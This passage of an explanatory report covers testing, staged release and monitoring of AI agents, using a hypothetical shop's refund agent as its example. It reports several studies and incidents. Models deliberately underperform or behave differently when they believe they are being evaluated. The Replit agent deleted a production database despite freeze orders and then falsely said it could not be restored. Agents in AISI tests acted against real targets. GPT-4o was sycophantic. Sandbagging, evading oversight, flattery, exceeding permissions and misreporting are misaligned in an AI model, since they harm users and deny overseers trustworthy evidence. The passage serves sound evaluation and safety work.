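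Other studies find small or inconsistent effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues gave 35 models, most of them small, the same harmful requests with different introductions. Only 21 of 140 effects were statistically significant.

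On average, the models in that study complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when the introduction said that the situation was real. Any hint that the reply mattered seems to have made the models more careful, whether or not it mentioned grading. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in one of them.

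Awareness can also accompany bad behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 through its training. In one test, the model learns that a high score will stop OpenAI from deploying it. Between a late stage of training and release, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and deliberately poor answers rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, which tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers don't yet know whether the model had improved or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

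The effect also depends on what the model infers the test is measuring. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B's rate of complying with requests was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of its limits. Counting how often a model mentions tests therefore can't show whether its safety scores are too high or too low.

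Such counts may also miss awareness that a model never states. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of six open models. At least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness, and the models seldom mentioned a test on the prompts that looked most test-like in their internal activity. Some of this internal signal may reflect only the format of the prompt. When Nayan and colleagues mixed the formats, so that real requests could look like exam questions, several models that had seemed good at spotting tests did no better than chance.

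Montoya, Haskins and Adams show in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a model can behave differently in tests and in use even when its reasoning doesn't mention being tested. They trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code more often in tests than in use, then removed every detected mention of being tested from its reasoning. The model still added the note more often in tests, by 7 percentage points, and a smaller model did so by 65 points. Because they had trained these models to behave differently, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

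This uncertainty already affects evaluators. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

The shop can measure the effect in its own agent with a metamorphic test, sending the same complaint from "Test User" and from a customer with an ordinary name and a believable order history. If the agent pays one of them more often, the team should make its other tests more realistic before trusting their scores.

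### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat requires only the text of the conversation. An agent's next step also depends on files, databases and websites, which have usually changed since the original run. Suppose the shop replays the conversation about the cracked kettle with a new model. The old agent looked up the order, so its trace contains the result of that lookup. If the new agent checks the customer's account first, the trace doesn't contain what that check would have returned.

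In any replay, the agent can't safely use the live systems. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that several companies' tests had effects outside the test environment in 2026.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model stand in for the tools. Whenever the agent calls a tool, this model writes a plausible result. Williams and colleagues gave it four sources of information:

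- The original run. If the agent makes the same call as before, it can get the same result, including any error that occurred at the time.
- A copy of the program code as it stood during the original run. The stand-in can carry out many commands on this copy and return the real output.
- A searchable collection of past tool calls and their results, which shows what such results usually look like.
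- Permission to read from online services, but not to change anything in them.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent by the company's own staff, using GPT-5.4. A single run can include hundreds of tool calls. They showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the start of a run and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the simulated ending passed for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four sources, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

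This is a large improvement, but it shows only that GPT-5.4 could not detect a difference. A better judge might find one. A simulation can also look realistic while getting an important detail wrong. For example, a made-up account history could seem normal and still lead the shop's agent to refuse a customer it would have helped if it had seen the real records.

A stronger check is whether the simulation reproduces known rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own past runs, the rates were close to those in the real runs, just about within the margin of error. The researchers then used the same runs to predict that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories when used inside the company. The match for GPT-5.4 is evidence that the simulated tools are realistic, but it can't test how well the method forecasts a new model's behaviour.

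The shop has an easier task than OpenAI because its agent uses only a few tools. Any lookup in a restored copy of the order database returns an exact answer, so the shop doesn't need a language model to make one up.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the company that runs a product has its users' private conversations. To find out whether outsiders could use public ones instead, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat. WildChat's creators collected them in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

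The forecasts were less accurate, but still useful. On average, they differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. An outsider using them to pick the better of two models would have been right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

OpenAI's companion study found that accuracy fell most for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where current use differs most from the chats of 2023. To study agents, auditors would need newer public records that include tool calls, but these are more likely to contain private files and customer data.

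Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, which makes some kinds of dishonesty harder to detect. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance. All these figures are for OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less accurately.

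### What replay cannot show

A replay contains only what people asked the previous model to do. If a new model is much better at programming, people will bring it larger programs, and the old conversations don't show how it handles them. Adding a tool to a product also changes what people ask for. If the shop lets its agent change delivery addresses as well as issue refunds, customers will start asking for address changes, and some will try to redirect other people's parcels. The team has to write tests for such requests itself.

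OpenAI's simulation also covers only one reply. In early experiments with chat, OpenAI found little benefit from simulating more than one, but the shop's agent might ask for an order number in that reply and issue the wrong refund two messages later. The team would need a simulated customer to continue the conversation to that point.

Replaying old conversations also can't reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where trouble is likely, then adjusting the estimate to account for the extra sampling, but this works only if the old conversations contain something that could trigger the failure. A small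 business has fewer conversations to replay, so it can miss much more common failures. If the shop replays 2,000 conversations without seeing a wrong refund, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 670, by the rule of three.

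## How are problems caught during and after a release?

Replaying old conversations can miss failures, so some will first happen to real customers. The shop can limit the damage by gradually releasing a new version to more customers, watching what happens, and returning to the old version if something goes wrong.

Suppose the team rewrites its system prompt to handle orders with several items. About once in 1,000 conversations, the new version refunds the whole order when only one item arrived broken, and the team doesn't know this. At 50,000 conversations a day, a release to everyone would cause about 50 of these refunds a day.

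### Use by the company's own staff

Employees are often the first users of a new version. They can describe problems in detail and tell developers what they were trying to do. But if the shop's staff hold 200 conversations with the agent, there is only an 18% chance that the wrong refund will occur at least once. Staff also know how the agent is supposed to work, so they may not write like a customer whose mugs arrived broken. Anthropic's staff did not at first reproduce the problems with Claude Code in their own use.

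Even staff use of a powerful agent can be risky. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. A period of restricted use followed before the model became widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI also monitors every run in which the model uses tools, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the run.

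### Running the new version unseen

The shop can also use shadow mode, which sends each customer's message to both versions but shows the customer only the old version's reply. This tests the new version on the real mix of messages without any customer seeing its mistakes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that testing only in isolated environments misses behaviour that appears only with real data and traffic. According to tianpan.co's *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (2026), running two models roughly doubles the cost of model calls, so the method suits a change of model better than a small edit to a prompt.

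Shadow mode is simple for a program that only returns an answer, but an agent also takes actions. If the old and new versions can both issue refunds, a customer gets her money back twice. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the new version simulated or read-only tools.

This prevents the second refund but, as in a replay, the customer's messages may not fit what the new version does. If the old version asks which mug broke when the new one has already tried to pay the refund, her reply answers a question the new version never asked. The old version may also refund the order just before the new one looks it up in the database. The new version then finds nothing left to refund, which hides the fault. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, warns that copied traffic can make two versions affect each other in unexpected ways like this.

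The shop can avoid the database problem by giving the new version a copy of the records as they were at the start of the conversation. Code can then compare the refunds the two versions try to make. If one version requested $45 and the other $15, the comparison would reveal the fault, as long as the new version reached that step before the conversations diverged. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions make.

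### Release to a small share of customers

In a staged release, some customers use the new version while the rest keep the old one. Engineers call the first stage a canary release, after the birds miners used to warn them of poisonous gas. The website tianpan.co suggests starting with 1% of traffic, or sometimes 0.1%.

The table shows how likely the shop is to see its fault in two days. If a failure occurs in an average of one in 1,000 conversations, the chance of it occurring at least once in 1,000 conversations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If monitoring catches only half of these failures, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%.

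| Share of customers | Conversations in two days | Chance that the fault occurs | Chance that the team notices it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 99% | 92% |

One wrong refund doesn't prove that the new version is worse, since the old version may also make wrong refunds. Detecting a rise from one failure in 1,000 conversations to two would take about 23,500 conversations with each version, by the formula for comparing pass rates. The new version would need more than nine days to handle that many at 5% of the shop's traffic. The team can often decide sooner if the trace shows that the model misapplied the new instructions about orders with several items.

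In an example from Google, a new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which engineers could mistake for ordinary variation, so they need separate figures for each version. They should also run the two versions at the same time. If they compare Monday's results for the new version with Sunday's for the old one, the difference may come from people's weekday and weekend habits.

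Keeping each customer on one version also helps, because a reply from the new version can change what the customer writes next. Some effects will still spread between versions. For example, if the new version writes a misleading note on an order, the old version may later read it and make a mistake.

Google recommends judging the first small stage by obvious problems such as crashes, and adding measures that need more data as the release expands. It advises using perhaps no more than a dozen measures. If each of 12 independent measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of harmless releases will set off at least one. Engineers may then start to ignore the alarms.

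The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. That estimate covers conventional software, but an agent's mistakes may be harder to notice because it keeps running and replying politely even when it makes them.

### Rolling back

If the old version is still running, the shop can return to it quickly just by redirecting its customers. The team has to restore the old model, prompt, tool descriptions and harness together, which it can't do if the provider has stopped offering the old model.

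A rollback doesn't reverse what the agent has done. The shop would still have to find the excessive refunds in its records and decide whether to ask for the money back. If the new version saved notes about customers, the old version will read them unless the team removes them.

### Randomised comparisons

The shop uses a staged release to look for signs of harm. It can run an A/B test to find out whether the new version is better, assigning customers to the two versions at random. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the versions. Anthropic notes that these tests can take days or weeks and reveal little about why a result changed.

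The result also depends on what the team measures. If the shop chose between versions by customer satisfaction, it might choose the one that refunds three mugs when only one is broken.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released an update that flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

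*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of the update. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies with a set of reward signals, and one of the changes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

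The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks before release. It generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning, citing three employees who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good figures against the testers' unease and decided to release the model.

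| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it to all users |
| Saturday and Sunday | Monitored early use and feedback, and concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late Sunday night | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
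| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed account |

The GPT‑4o update reached everyone within about a day, so OpenAI did much of its monitoring when the problem could no longer be limited to a small group of users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

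### Why approval was the wrong measure

People tend to like being told they are right. A user who asks whether to leave a job may rate an enthusiastic answer highly and discover only months later that the advice was bad. She also can't compare it with the more critical answer she didn't receive. OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

The A/B test was also a poor check on the training. Training had rewarded replies that earned a thumbs-up, and the test used the same kind of rating, along with users' preferences between replies and how they used the product. If flattery raised approval in training, it would probably raise approval in the test too.

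Frequent use has a similar weakness as a measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and MIT, including a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But the finding makes it hard to treat daily use as proof that the product is helping.

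In a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest miss was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the judgement of its expert testers. Testers' unease can also be wrong, and a company that stopped every release that felt odd to someone would release very little. The testers could have made their impression measurable by collecting the replies that bothered them and grading both versions for flattery.

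### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests and announce even small updates. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its release.

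By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy directly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so some improvement on a similar test was to be expected. The A/B test results are stronger evidence because they come from a random sample of real replies.

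In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. The company reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80%.

The promise to block releases is harder to check, because outsiders may never hear of an update the company withheld. The alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra can block a release inside the company, but they mainly cover dangerous actions, not flattery. OpenAI still had reasons to care about users' approval. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

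The GPT-4o update changed how a chat model talked and involved no tool calls, but some of its lessons apply to the shop. The shop should test changes together as well as one at a time, and it shouldn't judge refunds by the customer's rating alone. It can check a refund against the order, whereas nobody can look up how much praise a business idea deserves. But replacing the model, which let OpenAI stop the flattery, wouldn't recover money the shop had already refunded by mistake.

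### Measuring live behaviour without known answers

In a test, the team knows that a broken mug should lead to a $15 refund. In live use, the team has to work out afterwards whether the agent acted correctly, and each source of evidence is incomplete.

Complaints reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. According to Anthropic, however, few people complain, and those who do tend to report severe problems and seldom explain what went wrong. Customers are also unlikely to report an error that gives them too much money.

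The shop can also count customers who repeat a request or leave halfway through a conversation. These signals are easy to collect but ambiguous, since a customer who leaves may have given up or may have her answer. If she writes again the next day about the same order, the agent probably didn't solve her problem.

Error analysis on a random sample of live conversations will usually miss a rare fault. Staff who read 200 conversations a week have an 18% chance each week of seeing a failure that occurs in one in 1,000 conversations, the same chance as if they held 200 conversations themselves.

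OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a complaint can lead to a measurement. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed the word "goblin" in some of its replies and asked colleagues to count that as well. They found that use of the word had risen by 175% since the release.

After GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins became even more common, and OpenAI compared groups of users. Replies using a "Nerdy" personality setting made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as common per reply as in other replies. OpenAI found that a reward used to train that personality had favoured metaphors about creatures. It removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Employees soon noticed the habit in OpenAI's coding agent, and the company added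 an instruction to suppress it. The habit was harmless, but a more serious fault that comes from training could be corrected just as late.

### False alarms

Nobody can read 50,000 conversations a day, so teams use model graders to search them. A grader that is right most of the time can still be nearly useless for finding a rare failure, because most of the conversations it flags can be false alarms.

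Suppose the shop's grader detects 90% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 3% of the other conversations. Over two days with the new version fully released, it would produce these results:

| | Conversations | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 100 | 90 |
| No wrong refund | 99,900 | 2,997 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,087 |

Only 2.9% of the flagged conversations contain a wrong refund. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 3.1%, 31 times the true rate. If wrong refunds became twice as common, the number of flags would rise only to about 3,174, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

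If the team knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978 for tests that make mistakes. If the grader flags a share *r* of conversations, detects a share *d* of failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of good conversations, the estimated failure rate is

(*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

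Here that is (0.03087 − 0.03)/(0.9 − 0.03), which gives the correct rate of 0.1%. When failures are common, the uncorrected figure can be too low, because missed failures outnumber false alarms. With this grader, that happens when more than about 23% of conversations fail.

To measure the grader's error rates, people have to grade some of the same conversations. If they check 1,000 good conversations and the grader flagged 30 of them, its estimated false-alarm rate is 3%, with a standard error of about 0.54 percentage points. That standard error is more than five times the failure rate the shop wants to measure, so the corrected estimate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.3%. Reducing the standard error to half the failure rate would take more than 100,000 human grades. The correction therefore works much better for common failures than for rare ones.

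Human grades can also be wrong. When OpenAI compared an automated grader of factual accuracy with people, the two agreed on 75% of claims. A closer look at the disagreements showed that the automated grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

Comparing two versions adds another risk, because the grader may miss more failures in one than in the other. Suppose the old version fails in 5% of conversations and the new one in 6%, but the new one explains its mistakes so convincingly that the grader detects only 60% of them instead of 90%. If the team corrects both results using the grader's error rates on the old version, the estimated failure rates are 5.0% for the old version and 3.9% for the new one, so the worse version looks better.

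Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Comparing two small models on biology questions with one shared correction gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends checking *d* − *f* separately for each model, because the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small, and sharing it is misleading when the difference varies between models. The shop should therefore have people grade conversations from both versions.

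For a rare failure, it often helps to narrow the search before using the grader. Code can pick out every refund for more than one item. If there are 1,000 of these in two days, including all 100 wrong ones, the same grader would flag 90 wrong refunds and 27 correct ones, and staff could read all 117.

Measuring how many failures a monitor misses is harder, because nobody has a complete list of them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI can't yet measure this confidently for open-ended real use without more targeted tests. The shop could add invented traces with wrong refunds to the real ones and count how many of the invented ones the grader finds, though invented mistakes may be easier to spot.

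### Turning a failure into a regression test

After the team finds a wrong refund, it can add the case to its regression suite. The test replaces the real customer with an invented one who ordered three $15 mugs and received one broken. The agent passes if it refunds exactly $15. In a companion case, all three mugs are broken and the correct refund is $45.

The team should first run the new test on the faulty version, to confirm that the test can fail. This is much easier if the test recreates the situation in which the fault occurs. Suppose one conversation in 50 concerns a partly damaged order, and the fault occurs in 5% of those conversations and in no others. Sixty trials with a partly damaged order would have about a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once, compared with 6% for 60 conversations sampled from ordinary use.

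OpenAI similarly takes attacks that got past its safety training and reruns them on later models. Tests built from past failures misstate the failure rate in normal use, and they also put the older version at a disadvantage. Suppose two versions of the shop's agent each fail in 1% of conversations, but in unrelated ones. If the team builds its test suite from cases that the old version always fails, the old version will pass none of them and the new one about 99%, although customers will see as many failures as before.

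## When is it too risky to learn from release?

After the agent refunded all three mugs when only one was broken, the shop lost some money, corrected its prompt and added a regression test. A team that learns this way assumes that somebody will notice the failure, that the people affected can bear the harm, that the damage can be undone, and that they can learn something about later cases from it. A $30 overpayment roughly satisfies these assumptions, but many failures violate at least one.

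### Where the assumptions fail

Some actions can't be undone. If an agent gives a customer's new address to a former partner she is hiding from, the team can write a regression test to help prevent the same mistake, but it can't take the message back.

Rare, severe failures can cost far more than common ones and still go unnoticed in a small release. If the shop overpays by $30 once in 1,000 conversations, the average cost is three cents per conversation. Suppose the agent also has a one-in-a-million chance, in each conversation, of publishing the whole customer database, which would cost the shop $5 million. That averages $5 per conversation, but a two-day release to 1% of customers has only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. If the new version handled all 50,000 daily conversations, the first leak would come after about 20 days on average, and it could close the business.

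Other harm appears slowly. Pan and colleagues interviewed a team whose agent helps doctors obtain insurers' approval for treatment. The team learns of some mistakes only later, from financial losses or delays to patients. If a mistake takes 90 days to discover, the shop's agent will have held 4.5 million conversations by then. Its team may also have changed the model, so the evidence will be about a version it no longer uses.

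Hostile users adapt to what the agent does. Someone who finds a sentence that makes the agent refund undamaged goods can reuse it and post it online. A failure that happened once in a million conversations may then happen hundreds of times a day. Blocking that sentence stops one trick, and attackers will look for others. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their reliability measurements, so a high score on their scale is no evidence that an agent can resist such attacks.

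### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's production database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters by SaaStr's own count, but Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze. The platform also used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised, and the agent had permission to delete from it.

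The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he later recovered it himself. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty query results. Like any explanation from a model, this is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its restore function, and gave the agent access to Replit's recovery documentation. It also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but noted that they still did not enforce a true freeze.

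Separating the databases is the strongest of these repairs because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions. Under Replit's current rules, the agent can read a copy of the production database but cannot modify the database itself. The agent can still affect production indirectly, because changes it makes to the structure of the development database are applied to production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. But if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, publishing deletes that column's data.

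Recovery also has a time limit. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan can restore a production database to any point in the past seven days. If they notice a deletion more than seven days after it happened, they may lose the data permanently.

### A test that reached outsiders

Testing a risky agent instead of releasing it can still affect other people if the agent has internet access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes such a case in July 2026. The institute was measuring the cybersecurity skills of seven models, with internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

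AISI has found no resulting harm. It stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem, but the actions had begun three days earlier. AISI detected the problem through its general security monitoring because it had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

The institute had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a justification for internet access in each test and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. Scientific American reports that Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, sees a lack of monitoring as the common failure in this and similar incidents at AI companies.

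AISI cautions that it saw few such events, under unusual conditions, and can't yet estimate how likely they are elsewhere. The shop would run a similar risk if it connected a test agent to the real email system, because the agent could send invented refund notices to real customers.

### Release early or meet a threshold first?

LangChain argues for early release on the basis that nobody can foresee what users will write. It reports that successful teams treat "production as their primary teacher" and ship improvements within days instead of quarters. OpenAI has made a similar argument for its own gradual releases, which it calls iterative deployment.

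Rabanser and colleagues want reliability measurements to influence whether an agent is released. For example, an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from an isolated pilot to production. They compare this with aviation, where US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, and with nuclear power, where regulators set mandatory response times for reactor computers.

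Rabanser and colleagues would also raise the requirements as agents gain autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does, especially when its failures are unpredictable. They think human review explains why coding assistants became so popular despite their imperfect reliability.

A supporter of early release can reply that a threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to measure it. The shop's agent could have met any minimum score without being tested on a late claim from a customer in hospital. Waiting also leaves customers without a service that might already be better than the one they have. The Replit case gives some support to the argument for early release, since a single public failure led within days to a protection for all of Replit's users.

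Those who favour thresholds can answer that Replit learned that lesson through harm to Lemkin, and could have learned it with less harm. Separating development data from live data was already ordinary practice in software. A pilot in which staff approve every refund would also show the shop real messages without letting the agent pay anyone by itself. Rabanser and colleagues concede that developers can game reliability scores and that a company might use a good score to justify releasing too soon. They regard high reliability as necessary for release but not sufficient.

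Both sides accept that a team needs evidence from real use. They disagree mainly about how much an agent should be allowed to do while the team collects it.

Rabanser and colleagues don't say how high a particular company's threshold should be. The shop could base its threshold on the losses it can afford. If it can lose up to $500 a day to overpayments of $30 each, it can accept an overpayment in about one in 3,000 conversations. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 9,000 test runs without an overpayment to show that the agent meets this threshold.

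The same budget of $500 a day would allow one $5 million leak every 10,000 days, or one in 500 million conversations. The shop would need 1.5 billion test runs without a leak to show that the agent meets that limit. A threshold is therefore practical for overpayments but not for the leak, which the shop has to prevent by denying the agent access to the whole customer database.

### Limiting what a failure can do

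Pan, Hong and Xie recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's while restricting its access like that of an untrusted program. Developers then have to turn the description into permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. For the shop, these might be:

| Limit | How the shop applies it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can see and refund only the orders of the customer it is serving | It refunds the wrong one of her orders |
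| Cap per order | Code blocks refunds above $100 | It makes many small mistakes |
| Daily cap | Automatic refunds stop at $120,000 a day | Honest customers wait when the shop reaches the cap |
| Delay | The shop holds each payment for 24 hours | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
| Human approval | Staff approve any refund after day 30 | Staff approve a mistake |

The cap has to apply to the total refunded on an order. If the code checks each payment separately, the agent could refund $145 in two parts.

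The daily cap limits the damage from a trick that spreads online. Suppose 2,500 customers a day normally receive refunds averaging $40, or $100,000 in total. If all 50,000 of a day's conversations ended in a fraudulent $100 refund, the shop would lose $5 million. With the cap, it can lose at most $120,000 a day. Attackers could still use up the cap and leave honest customers waiting, so the shop needs staff who can take over.

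Delaying a payment by a day gives the shop time to reverse it, but makes refunds slower. Delays are less useful for messages because customers expect an immediate answer, so the shop can instead limit what the agent can reveal.

Code should also enforce the human approval step. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

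Many teams already work within such limits. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that investigates outages but can only write bug reports for engineers. Other agents make changes in an isolated copy of the system, and those changes must pass automatic checks before they reach the live system. Another agent has only the access rights of the employee using it. Just over half of the surveyed agents mainly served a company's own employees. The interviewed teams said that mistakes do less harm inside the company and that experts are close by.

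The main figures in *Measuring Agents in Production* come from different groups of respondents:

| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People checked the agent's results | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The team had no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

The survey included 86 systems in production or pilot use, but respondents could skip questions, and only 31 answered the one about evaluation methods. Of those, 74% used human evaluation, which Pan and colleagues describe as the method these teams mainly relied on. But respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also used model graders. The 31 answers were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% would run from about 57% to 86%.

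The researchers collected these answers between April and November 2025, so today's agents may have more freedom. The study also can't show whether limits helped these projects succeed, because it included only agents that had reached at least a pilot, and failed projects may have used the same limits.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah loosens the limits on an agent in stages. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's plan:

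| Stage | Patients | Doctors' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not given |

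If doctors find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. After 500 without an error, the bound falls to about 0.6%, or six errors per 1,000 prescriptions. That rate may be tolerable for acne, which the company calls low risk and well understood, but it would be alarming for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

To reach the pilot's next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If doctors disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, that is 95% agreement, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%.

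Requiring no serious adverse events among 500 patients is also a weak test, because a serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in a group that size. In the first stage, doctors can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient gets it, so a clean record there is evidence about the AI and the doctors together, not the AI alone.

If the service later treats 1,000 new patients a month and 1% of prescriptions are wrong, ten patients a month will receive a wrong one. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, but on average nine of the ten will fall outside it. Doctors will see each of those nine only if the patient reports a side effect or the case is escalated for another reason.

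An AI that disagrees with a doctor is not always wrong, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. In that pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Doctors were to check its decisions in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended during the first five months. When the first doctor did not approve a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case, and counting approval by either doctor raised the figure to 97%. This shows that doctors often disagree, but the method could only raise the AI's score, because the second doctor reviewed only refusals.

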